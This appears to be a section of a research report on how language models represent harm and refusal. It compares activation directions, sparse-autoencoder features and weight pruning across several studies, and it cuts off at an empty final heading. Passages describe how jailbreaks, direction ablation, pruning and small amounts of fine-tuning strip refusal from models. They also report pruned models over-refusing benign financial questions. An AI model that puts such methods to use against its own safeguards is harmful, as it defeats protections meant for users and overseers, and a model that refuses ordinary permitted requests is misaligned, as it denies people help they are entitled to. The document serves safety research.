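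Many of the accepted harmful requests came from a different dataset than the refused ones, because the models refused almost everything in the original datasets. Differences in style between the datasets could shift the scores, but they are unlikely to explain why the same requests switched groups from one position to the other.

Models refused some harmless requests even though their activations at the end of those requests resembled their activations for other harmless requests. Something other than the harm signal, perhaps a word such as "strangle", must have contributed to these refusals, so refusal can depend only partly on recognising harm.

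### Two directions with a low cosine

Zhao and colleagues next computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama-2, the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. This is higher than usual for random directions in a space of that size, but low compared with the 0.57 between the refusal direction and the activations of refused requests.

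Harm and refusal are similarly separate in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, a model that reasons before it answers. A weak harm signal does not explain this low cosine, because the average activations of harmful and harmless requests lay five standard deviations apart along the harm direction. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) locates the harm signal mainly in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal grows into the late layers. The cosine between the two stayed within ±0.10 at every layer.

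However, *HARC* (2026) finds that the cosine similarity between the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B varies with depth and is lowest in the late layers. Researchers who compared the directions at different layers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

A low cosine also doesn't rule out dependence, as the toy calculation with a topic and a refusal signal showed. A better test is to change the harm signal and see whether refusal changes. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the activations of harmless requests, Llama-3 refused up to 94% of them, compared with 100% when they added the refusal direction. Because the cosine between the two directions is low, most of this effect probably came from later layers turning the harm signal into a refusal. The effect was much weaker in Llama-2 and Qwen2, and Zhao and colleagues speculate that a harm signal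 is not always enough to cause a refusal.

### The reply-inversion test

Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so this experiment alone cannot show that the directions mean different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. "No" could begin a refusal, but here it means the request is harmless.

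For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction made it answer "Certainly", as it would for a harmful request, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

These results suggest that refusal depends on recognising harm, but recognition does not depend on refusal. Changing the harm signal altered both the model's judgement of the request and its refusals, while changing the refusal signal altered refusals but mostly not the judgement. If so, a developer who damaged the harm signal could also weaken refusal, but one who damaged the refusal signal would leave recognition mostly intact.

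The comparison was not perfectly matched. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had almost no effect when applied to the request alone. They also had to word the question differently for different models, since these small models sometimes answered the original request instead.

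A later replication in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* had mixed results. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it at first reversed 23%, but in a stricter test against a random direction of the same length it reversed none and pushed replies slightly towards "safe". The same paper finds that refusal responds to harm in two of four models and to moral content more broadly in a third, while the fourth is unclear. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* also describes a harm signal that died out before the output when it was added at a middle layer. The route from recognition to refusal may therefore differ considerably between models.

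### When refusal fails but recognition remains

A jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusal, could work by making the request look harmless to the model or by suppressing the refusal directly. Arditi and colleagues found that one jailbreak greatly weakened the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. They noted that earlier work had found a representation of harmfulness that jailbreaks barely changed. The two findings are compatible if harm and refusal are separate signals.

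Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harm signal often stayed high, and that persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm signal as well. They also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of accepted harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm signal on those requests was almost unchanged. Models can therefore still recognise harm after they stop refusing, which is half of a double dissociation.

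The same distinction may explain why models are often less safe in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests separately whether harmfulness can be read from the activations and whether the harmfulness direction affects refusal. As its title indicates, it attributes the failures to models recognising harm but not refusing.

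### Harmfulness by topic

To find out whether models represent different harms in the same way, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each of several categories, such as hate, adult content and political campaigning. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. The harmfulness directions also differed by category in Llama-2 and Llama-3, though less in Llama-2.

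As in the earlier example of the equilateral triangle, some of this similarity arises because all the directions start from the same harmless average. If two category averages lie at the same distance $D$ from the harmless average and at distance $d$ from each other, the cosine between their directions is

$$\cos = 1 - \frac{d^2}{2D^2}$$

At the end of the request, a cosine of 0.6 gives $d \approx 0.89D$, so the harmful categories lay nearly as far from one another as from harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, a cosine of 0.89 gives $d \approx 0.47D$, so they lay about half as far from one another as from harmless requests. In this simplified picture, the harmfulness directions have little in common beyond their shared starting point, while the refusal directions have much more.

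Zhao and colleagues checked the difference with the reply-inversion task. They took harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence and subtracted the harmfulness direction of one category at a time. Qwen2 answered "No" to all the requests when they subtracted the direction for the requests' own category or the one for adult content. It answered "No" to only 32% when they subtracted the direction for political campaigning, and to 52% when they subtracted the average direction over all categories. The model therefore recognised one harm using components that it did not use for every other harm.

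This suggests that models recognise harm by topic and pass the result to a shared refusal step. In the simplest version, the refusal signal $\beta$ is a weighted sum of the harm signals $\alpha_t$ for each topic $t$:

$$\beta = \sum_t w_t\,\alpha_t$$

If unlearning reduced the harm signal for biology to zero, the model might stop refusing biology requests, but $\beta$ would be unchanged for a request about hacking. If unlearning damaged the step that computes or uses $\beta$, refusals would weaken on every topic. A developer who removes hazardous biology should therefore also test refusals on other topics to find out which part of the model was damaged.

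The category results may partly reflect the subject of the requests. Hateful requests differ from harmless ones in subject as well as in harm, so the direction computed from the difference between their average activations may capture both. But refusals begin with much the same words whatever the topic, which would make the activations just before them similar. To isolate harm, researchers could compare harmful and harmless requests on the same subject. If the directions still differed by category, recognition would be specific to the kind of harm. If they became alike, Zhao and colleagues would have partly measured the topic itself, and subtracting it would have lowered the model's judgement of harm. That would be the worse result for a developer who wants to remove a topic.

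Zhao and colleagues also used the harm signal to build a safeguard, Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. In Qwen2 it caught 75% of persuasive jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. But it identified only 21.5% of the sexual content in a separate moderation dataset. The figure rose to 94.1% after they added about 50 examples of that category. Many texts in that dataset are comments rather than requests, so format may have contributed as much as topic to the initial failure.

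### Suppressing harm features

The harmfulness direction is an average over many requests, and it may combine several things that the model represents separately. The sparse autoencoders introduced earlier can separate these. Each one learns a large set of directions $d_j$, usually several times as many as the activation has numbers, and approximates each activation $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

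where $b$ is a constant and most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero for any given token. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. Each direction is called a feature. To guess what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts on which it is strongest. A feature that is active on "bomb", "grenade" and "explosive" probably has to do with explosives. They can then change the strength of one feature, rebuild the activation and let the model continue.

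Yeo and colleagues identified the features in Gemma and Llama that most affected refusal in each of seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. They called these refusal features, and treated the features specific to some categories as harm features. Suppressing the refusal features reduced refusals much more than suppressing the harm features, even within the category that the harm features came from. As Zhao and colleagues found with directions, recognition of harm varied by topic and the refusal step was largely shared.

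The main evidence that the refusal features depend on the harm features is the result reported earlier, that suppressing only the harm features roughly halved the strength of the refusal features. It also made the model less likely to begin its reply with "I", the usual first word of a refusal. The probability fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 when Yeo and colleagues suppressed random features. The random set was 100 times larger than the set of harm features, so general disruption to the model is unlikely to explain the effect.

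The method somewhat favours this result. Yeo and colleagues began with features whose directions resembled the refusal direction and kept those that influenced refusal, so harm features with no effect on refusal would have been excluded. They classified features as harm or refusal by how many categories they appeared in, without independently testing what the features meant. They also pushed the harm features to negative values, well outside their normal range, which may have exaggerated the effect. The experiment shows that some topic-specific features help to cause refusals, but it does not measure how much of a model's harm recognition contributes to them.

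Yeo and colleagues also compared disguised harmful requests with their plain versions. When the disguise succeeded, Llama's refusal features were 40% weaker than on the plain version, but its harm features were only 10% weaker. In Gemma, the reductions were 73% for refusal features and 49% for harm features. The disguise therefore seems to have suppressed refusal in Llama while leaving its recognition of harm mostly intact, whereas in Gemma it weakened both.

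Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, examined the same two models and found a less orderly mechanism. They searched for sets of features whose removal made a model comply with a request it had refused, and found 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Most were associated with punctuation or programming, and only some with harm or violence. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen features almost never had the same effect, so the selected features mattered, even though most of their descriptions had no obvious connection to refusal.

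Many of the features were inactive on the prompts where they seemed necessary for refusal. When Prakash and colleagues removed the other features but kept these, the models again refused many of the requests, probably because the inactive features switch on when others are suppressed and serve the same function. Such a backup would make refusal look less dependent on harm recognition than it is, because refusal could survive the loss of one harm feature while still depending on harm recognition. It would also help developers, because if unlearning damaged some of the features behind refusal, others could compensate.

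In an exploratory test, Prakash and colleagues strengthened some of these backup features while Gemma answered harmless questions. At moderate strength, the model described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher strength it refused to discuss meditation at all. This is consistent with a sequence in which the model first judges harm and then refuses, but they did not see such harm judgements in Llama.

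The labels researchers give to features are also unreliable. Prakash and colleagues sorted features into categories of harm by which prompts activated them, and three human annotators then classified the features from their descriptions and example texts. The two sets of labels agreed in only 13.42% of cases. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. The measured effects of suppressing a set of features are therefore more trustworthy than the claim that the set represents harm.

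### Recognising harm and knowing the subject

None of these experiments measured hazardous knowledge. Their harmfulness directions come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and their harm features come from requests that a model refuses. As the earlier nerve agent example showed, a model may need far less knowledge to recognise a dangerous question than to answer it. Even if harm recognition and refusal were completely separate, the knowledge needed to answer a dangerous question could overlap with either.

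Some evidence suggests that models' recognition of harm is fairly shallow. In an example from Yeo and colleagues, the harm features respond to individual words such as "bomb". If a model recognises harm from such words, unlearning could remove the technical details without affecting refusal, as long as the model still associates the words with harm.

But recognising harm involves more than spotting words. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the activations for harmless requests with violent vocabulary grouped with those for other harmless requests, so the models must have used context to tell strangling a person from the trading strategy called a strangle. General knowledge is enough to make that distinction, but recognising some dangerous requests takes specialist knowledge. A request to change one part of a protein might contain no alarming words and be dangerous only because of what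 the change does. To recognise that request as harmful, a model would need some of the biology that a developer wants to remove.

To test this, an experiment could sort hazardous requests by how much expertise it takes to see the danger, then measure the harm signal before and after unlearning. If recognition relies on the removed knowledge, the signal should weaken most on requests whose danger only an expert would notice. If it relies on familiar words, the signal should change little on requests that contain them. Epifantsev and colleagues have studied hazardous knowledge more directly by measuring the refusal direction on WMDP questions, and Wei and colleagues have looked for the separation in a model's weights.

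## Evidence from weights on producing harmful answers and refusing

Activations show which signals are present while a model processes a request, but not which weights produce them or what else those weights do. To find out, researchers use pruning, a form of ablation that sets chosen weights to zero. If pruning can remove refusal without impairing the ability to answer, and can remove the ability to answer harmful requests without impairing refusal, then the two rely at least partly on different weights.

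### Pruning the weights behind refusal

Wei and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal could be removed separately from a model's general abilities. They pruned the weights they had identified as serving mainly safety, about 3% of the total in Llama-2 chat models. The 7-billion-parameter model went from refusing all the harmful test requests to answering over 90% of them. Its average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and language understanding stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before pruning.

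This worked only because they first excluded the weights that also ranked high for general ability. When they pruned the top-ranked safety weights without this step, refusal disappeared but accuracy also fell to about 35%. The weights that matter most for refusal therefore also matter for ordinary language, and only the remaining refusal weights are separate from general ability.

They also pruned attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. More than half of the heads carried enough information to tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But pruning the most accurate heads separated refusal from general ability less well than pruning individual weights. A component can therefore carry information about whether an instruction is harmful without producing the refusal.

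### Scoring weights for harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, published in April 2026 and later revised, Hadas Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights that produce harmful answers when the model does not refuse. Boyi Wei and Peter Henderson worked on both this study and the earlier one. Both studies score a weight's importance by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss and averaging over examples, but this one keeps the sign.

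Each example pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus its score. The weight in the earlier example, 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2, now scores −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer about 10% less likely. Weights with negative scores therefore help produce harmful answers, and only these weights were candidates for pruning.

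Keeping the sign also means that a weight scoring −0.1 on one harmful answer and 0.1 on another averages zero, so the method favours weights that support harmful answers consistently. Orgad and colleagues ignored the sign for ordinary tasks because they wanted to protect every weight that mattered for those tasks. They then took the top-ranked weights for harmful answers, excluded the ones that mattered for ordinary tasks, and pruned the rest, as Wei and colleagues had done for refusal.

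Each set of scores was computed from 412 examples. The harmful answers came from copies of the models that no longer refused, and the ordinary answers from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The main experiments used the aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

### The effect on harmful answers and its cost

Orgad and colleagues greatly reduced harmful answers by pruning about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the models' parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.001% is about 80,000 weights. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated score from 0 for a refusal or useless answer to 1 for a specific and fully compliant one. An aligned model would score low by refusing, so they tested the models in conditions that bypassed refusal, including one in which they had disabled it.

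In the hardest of the main tests, which combined two ways of bypassing refusal, pruning could reduce harmfulness by 82% to 95%, depending on the model, while lowering scores on TriviaQA, a test of general factual recall, by at most five percentage points. The requests in this test came from the same dataset as those used to choose the weights. On a separate dataset, under the same conditions, Llama's harmfulness score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35. The smaller pruned Qwen model scored 0.13, but the larger one scored 0.46 and could still produce a good deal of harmful content. The pruned weights are important for producing harmful answers, but they are clearly not the whole mechanism.

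Two controls suggest that the choice of weights mattered more than their number. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size from each part of the model had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability. Pruning the next-ranked weights for harmful answers reduced harmfulness, but less than pruning the top-ranked ones.

Orgad and colleagues also found that pruning weights chosen using one category of harm, such as malware, substantially reduced harmful answers in another, such as privacy violation. This held for almost every pair of categories they tested. They excluded requests that belonged to both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped with each other, but their overlap with a set chosen for TriviaQA was close to zero.

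Pruning slightly reduced general ability. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B. Average accuracy on a set of reasoning and language tests fell by five points in Llama and four in Qwen. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models had become more cautious.

### A double dissociation between producing and refusing

Orgad and colleagues distinguished four abilities: producing a harmful answer, refusing the request, detecting that it is harmful, and explaining why. They pruned the weights for each in turn and measured all four. The table gives the results of pruning the weights for producing harmful answers.

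| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-14B, before | Qwen2.5-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1)* | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful* | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful* | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5)* | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
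| Refusals when asked to explain the harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Refusals when asked to detect harm | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |

*For these measures, the researchers supplied the opening of the answer so that the model would not simply refuse.

When Orgad and colleagues pruned weights for producing harmful answers, production almost disappeared but refusal remained. When they pruned weights for refusal, the refusal rate fell to 6% in Llama and 4% in Qwen, but both models could still produce harmful answers, with scores of 0.73 and 0.78. Production and refusal therefore show a double dissociation.

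Models that had lost the ability to produce harmful answers could also still detect harmful requests and explain the harm, though somewhat less well. Llama recognised all the harmful requests but labelled almost a third of the harmless ones harmful too. The average of its accuracies on the two kinds of request fell from about 98% to 84%. The models could still explain the harm quite well, but only when the researchers supplied the beginning of the explanation.

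The search also found that the weights needed for refusal are concentrated in fewer layers than those needed for producing harmful answers. Pruning the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers removed refusal as effectively as pruning them across the whole model. For production, pruning had to cover half the layers in Llama, and no band covering half the layers was enough in either Qwen model. A change confined to a few layers could therefore disable refusal, if those layers were the ones refusal depends on, while leaving most of the weights for harmful answers intact.

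Pruning refusal weights impaired the recognition of harm more than the activation experiments would suggest. Zhao and colleagues had found that changing the refusal direction mostly left the model's judgement of harm unchanged. But after Orgad and colleagues pruned the refusal weights, Qwen labelled only 63% of harmful requests harmful, and Llama labelled 39% of harmless requests harmful. Explanations of the danger also got worse, partly because Llama tended to answer the request instead.

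They also tested removing refusal with Wei and colleagues' earlier method, which prunes about 2,600 times as many weights. Qwen's explanations were then fluent but wrong. For example, its objection to a request about pirating software was that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. A weight can contribute to several directions, so pruning it may affect recognition even where removing only the refusal direction does not.

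The opposite test, pruning the weights used to detect harmful requests, did not settle whether a model must recognize a request as harmful to refuse it. After pruning, Qwen answered "no" to nearly every question about whether a request was harmful, but it still refused 81% of harmful requests. This might mean that refusal can work without recognition. But Qwen also answered "no" for every harmless request, so it may only have lost the ability to answer "yes". Orgad and colleagues could not remove detection from Llama without also damaging its factual recall and ability to write coherently.

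They report that the sets of weights for the four abilities hardly overlap, with Jaccard indices below 0.033. This low overlap is weaker evidence of separation than the behavioural results, for two reasons. First, the sets are so small that the index expected by chance is about 0.000005, so even an index of 0.001 would be about 200 times the chance level. Second, separate sets can serve the same ability. In the earlier control, the next-ranked weights did not overlap with the top-ranked ones, yet pruning them also reduced harmful answers.

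### Signs that the two remain coupled

Two abilities can show a double dissociation and still affect each other. Refusals became more common after Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for production, so some of those weights probably suppress refusal in the intact model. In the table, Qwen's refusal rate on requests only to explain the harm rose from 1% to 99%. The pruned model could still explain the harm, but it refused to unless the researchers supplied the opening of its answer.

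Pruning also affected responses on harmless topics. Orgad and colleagues wrote benign questions about financial advice, an area where models often refuse harmful requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate on the benign questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1% after pruning. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14-billion-parameter model began to apologise in 73% of its replies and the larger one in about 46%.

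The reduction in harmful answers persisted when refusal was disabled, so extra refusals cannot explain all of it. In those tests, the pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text. Pruning therefore seems to have both weakened the models' ability to produce harmful answers and made them more likely to refuse. Either effect would make a model look safer to a developer who measured only answers to harmful requests, and that developer might miss the over-refusal.

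### Factual recall does not separate as cleanly

Producing harmful answers and refusing are both behaviours, whereas this report concerns hazardous knowledge. The most relevant experiment is a control in which Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to factual recall. They scored weights using answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, set aside those important for ordinary tasks, and pruned increasing numbers of the rest. In all three models, the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy.

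Pruning in the other direction had a much smaller effect, as removing the ability to produce harmful answers lowered factual accuracy by only a few points. The simplest explanation is that a model must recall facts to produce a specific harmful answer, but does not need the weights peculiar to harmful answers to recall facts. Production would then depend on recall even though the weights chosen for the two abilities hardly overlapped.

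Orgad and colleagues suggest another explanation. Weights used for facts may also serve basic language processing, so pruning them would impair many abilities at once, including the ability to produce harmful answers. Removing knowledge through unlearning works as intended if harmful answers fail because the model lacks facts, but it might also weaken refusal if they fail because the model's language processing is damaged.

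The control doesn't show which of these possibilities holds for refusal, because it measured factual accuracy and harmfulness but not how often the models refused. Its questions were also about general trivia, and facts about pathogens may be more or less concentrated in particular weights than trivia is. A direct test would score weights on hazardous questions, prune them, and then measure refusals on the same topic and on others.

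The same paper offers evidence that hazardous knowledge remains after a model loses the ability to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, and much of that ability returned. The models' later answers covered several types of harm, and 30 examples could hardly have taught them everything in those answers, so most of the underlying knowledge must have survived pruning.

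Recovery was incomplete, however. Some answers looked harmful but lacked useful content, and the automated score often did not distinguish them from useful ones. A second model rated how useful the text would be to a malicious user. The median score was 9 out of 10 for fine-tuned models that had not been pruned, while the pruned ones received low scores more often. Pruning may have removed some knowledge, or the brief training may not have fully restored access to it.

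A developer who tests unlearning only by asking for dangerous answers could therefore conclude that a model has lost the knowledge when it has only lost the ability to produce those answers. Orgad and colleagues aimed to disable that ability and did not try to erase facts.

### When the separation appears in training

Orgad and colleagues repeated the pruning on successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 to find out when the production of harmful answers becomes separable. OLMo 3 is a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. After pretraining, these stages include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training; and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for its own answers.

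The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers that pruning achieved without lowering TriviaQA accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The last column gives results for models whose refusal had also been disabled, which was possible only for the instruction-trained versions.

| OLMo 3 checkpoint | Reduction with refusal in place | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | — |
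| Mid-training | 55% | — |
| Long-context training | 78% | — |
| SFT | 82% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After SFT, pruning reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse more. The refusal rate rose from 46% to 96%, and most of the reduction disappeared when refusal was disabled. From DPO onwards, pruning reduced harmful answers even with refusal disabled, so something other than refusal had become separable from general ability.

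Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment training reorganises the model. But each checkpoint had also received more training than the one before, and they acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could show whether DPO was the cause. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions without explicit safety training, pruning with refusal disabled reduced harmful answers by only 40% for the same loss of accuracy. This suggests that instruction training alone is not enough to reorganise the model in this way.

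Model size also seems to matter. In aligned Qwen2.5 models, pruning could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. It could at 7 billion, but with a considerable loss of general ability, and the separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

### The search for a safety subspace

Other evidence from weights seems to contradict this separation. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety occupies its own subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. If it did, a developer could fine-tune a model and then filter out the part of the change that affects safety.

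They first subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version, which gives the change made by alignment. For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition splits this change into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. The top $k$ directions, collected in a matrix $U_k$, were the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of the new change $\Delta$ that lay in this subspace:

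$$\tilde{\Delta} = U_k U_k^{\top}\Delta$$

The subspace carried the effects of both harmful and mathematical training, whereas a subspace specific to safety should carry few of the mathematical effects. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the top half of the directions preserved 57% of the gain in mathematics and 69% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 43% and 35% for the same number of random directions. The top directions therefore mattered more than random ones for both tasks. Their effect may have been somewhat stronger for harmfulness, but the two scales are hard to compare.

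Ponkshe and colleagues next mixed harmful examples into the mathematical training data and removed the candidate subspace from the resulting weight change. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical performance. Removing the top directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones, but reduced mathematical performance faster. Results were similar when they took the subspace from the weight change produced by training base models specifically for safety, and when they used DPO for the safety training.

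In case the safety subspace lay somewhere else, they also compared the main directions of different changes directly. For two sets of perpendicular directions $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ members, they measured

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top} Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_V^{\top}Q_W$. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. A shared safety subspace should make the changes from alignment and from harmful training overlap most, because both affect safety. That pair never had the largest overlap in any layer or model.

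The same measure also failed to isolate safety in activations, since two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematical prompts. This result is compatible with the harmfulness directions found by comparing average activations, because two groups can share a subspace and still be easy to tell apart. For example, if harmful prompts have activations (3, 1) and (3, −1), and harmless prompts have (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), both groups span the same plane and their overlap is 1. But the first number is positive for every harmful prompt and negative for every harmless one.

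### Whether the studies disagree

Ponkshe and colleagues say that their results are compatible with experiments that control refusal through a direction in the activations. They dispute the stronger claim that safety has its own stable subspace, which developers could preserve or remove without affecting what the model learns. Comparing the measurements also resolves much of the apparent conflict with Orgad and colleagues.

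First, the two groups chose components differently. Orgad and colleagues ranked weights by their estimated effect on harmful answers and excluded those important for ordinary tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much of the change in weights they accounted for. The size of a change does not determine how much it affects behaviour. For example, if a change has two perpendicular parts of lengths 10 and 0.1, the smaller accounts for about 0.01% of the squared size, so it would rank last even if refusal depended on it entirely.

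Pruning a finished model tests which of its weights it needs for an ability, while projecting a fine-tuning change tests whether further training affects safety through separate directions. An ability can depend on a few weights in the finished model, and further training can still restore or override it through other weights.

Wei and colleagues had already found evidence of this. After they fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 ordinary instructions, it answered 94% of harmful requests. Freezing the most safety-relevant weights during training barely changed this figure, and freezing about two-thirds of the weights only lowered it to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning created new routes around the original safety mechanism. The recovery of harmful answers after pruning is consistent with this explanation.

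"Safety" also means different things in these studies. Wei and colleagues pruned weights involved in refusal, while Orgad and colleagues separated refusal from producing, detecting and explaining harmful content. Ponkshe and colleagues used a single harmfulness score, which rises both when a model refuses less and when its harmful answers become more complete. Their method could therefore miss a separation between refusing and producing harmful answers.

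Model size may account for some of the remaining difference. Ponkshe and colleagues used no model above 7 billion parameters, and Orgad and colleagues found that separation was weak or had side effects in the smaller Qwen models. To test this, researchers could apply both methods to the same models across a range of sizes. If pruning still isolated the production of harmful answers in models where the subspaces did not separate, the choice of method would explain the difference. If the subspaces also began to separate in larger models, size would explain at least part of it.

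## Hazardous facts a model states in one format and refuses in another

The pruning experiments measured factual recall on general trivia, which there is no reason to refuse. Epifantsev and colleagues measured recall and refusal on the same hazardous questions from WMDP by comparing two models' answers in multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

### The same questions with and without options

Epifantsev and colleagues made the open versions by removing the four options and rewording 830 questions, such as those beginning "Which of the following", so that they made sense on their own. A model may refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next, so they put each open question to Llama-3.1-8B ten times and to Qwen3-8B eight times. Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%.

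In multiple choice, both models almost always answered with a letter, even on questions Llama had refused in most of its attempts. The usual WMDP scoring considers only the four letters, but Epifantsev and colleagues took the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary, so the model could have begun a refusal instead.

Accuracy in multiple choice had no statistically significant correlation with the number of refusals. Qwen refused so rarely that its results rest on only 67 questions, of which it answered 40 correctly in multiple choice.

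These models could therefore retrieve a hazardous fact without refusing. The results also suggest that refusal does not depend on knowing the particular fact, because if it did, the models would have refused more often when they knew the answer. However, lucky guesses could hide a weak relationship between knowing the fact and refusing. Refusal might also depend on broader knowledge of the field, which the experiment did not vary.

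A WMDP score therefore does not measure whether a model's refusals work, and Epifantsev and colleagues recommend that evaluators report results on open-ended questions alongside multiple-choice scores.

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine. Models that had to answer in a set format did not refuse even potentially hazardous questions, and a check of 1,600 randomly chosen outputs found no refusals. But the format may not be the reason, because models rarely refuse medical questions in any format. In *HealMed* (2026), four commercial models answered open medical questions in nine languages, and GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate, at 0.44%.

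### When the letter and the refusal appear

To see how the format changes the model's processing, Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which estimates what the model would say next if it had to answer from a middle layer. For layer $\ell$, the estimated probability of token $y$ after prompt $x$ is

$$p^{(\ell)}(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(A_\ell\,h^{(\ell)}(x) + b_\ell\big)\Big)_y$$

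where $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ translate the activation $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ into the form it would have at the last layer. The rest of the formula is the model's own output step, in which LN rescales the activation, $W_U$ gives every token a score and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

They tracked the probabilities of the correct letter and of "I", which begins 99.5% of Llama's refusals but only 1.7% of its other responses. In multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. It rose the same way whether or not the model refused the open version of the question, and the probability of "I" stayed near zero throughout. On open questions, the probability of "I" rose gradually in Llama, from about layer 11 to layer 25, and rose more on questions that Llama usually refused.

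The multiple-choice lens may have missed a refusal signal that began in the middle layers and then disappeared. Epifantsev and colleagues trained a separate lens for each format to match the model's final output. In multiple choice, that output was almost always a letter, so the training did little to make the lens show such a signal.

The refusal direction, computed from BeaverTails prompts, gives a second measurement that does not rely on the lens. The table shows the direction's cosine similarity with Llama's activations at layer 11, where the signal was clearest.

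| Prompt | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, for comparison | 0.03 |
| Usually refused WMDP questions, as multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, as open questions | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful prompts, for comparison | 0.34 |

By this measure, hazardous questions in multiple choice looked almost like harmless prompts. The refusal signal was probably weaker in this format. The options and instructions may also have lowered the cosine by adding other content to the activation, which increases its norm, but the norm would have to be about three times as large to explain the whole difference.

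Llama refused the open questions in most attempts, but their cosines were only about a quarter of the way from those of the harmless prompts to those of the harmful ones. The model may represent WMDP questions as less harmful than the comparison prompts, or a direction computed from BeaverTails may fit technical questions poorly. In Qwen, the cosines were in the same order but all close to zero.

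When Epifantsev and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama's activations, the letters it chose on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, while the refusal signal on open questions weakened. This fits the earlier finding that removing refusal leaves general knowledge intact, and extends it to hazardous knowledge. The test is not demanding, though, because there was very little to remove. The direction's cosine with the activation was 0.035, so it accounted for about 0.1% of the activation's squared length.

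### Does choosing a letter suppress refusal?

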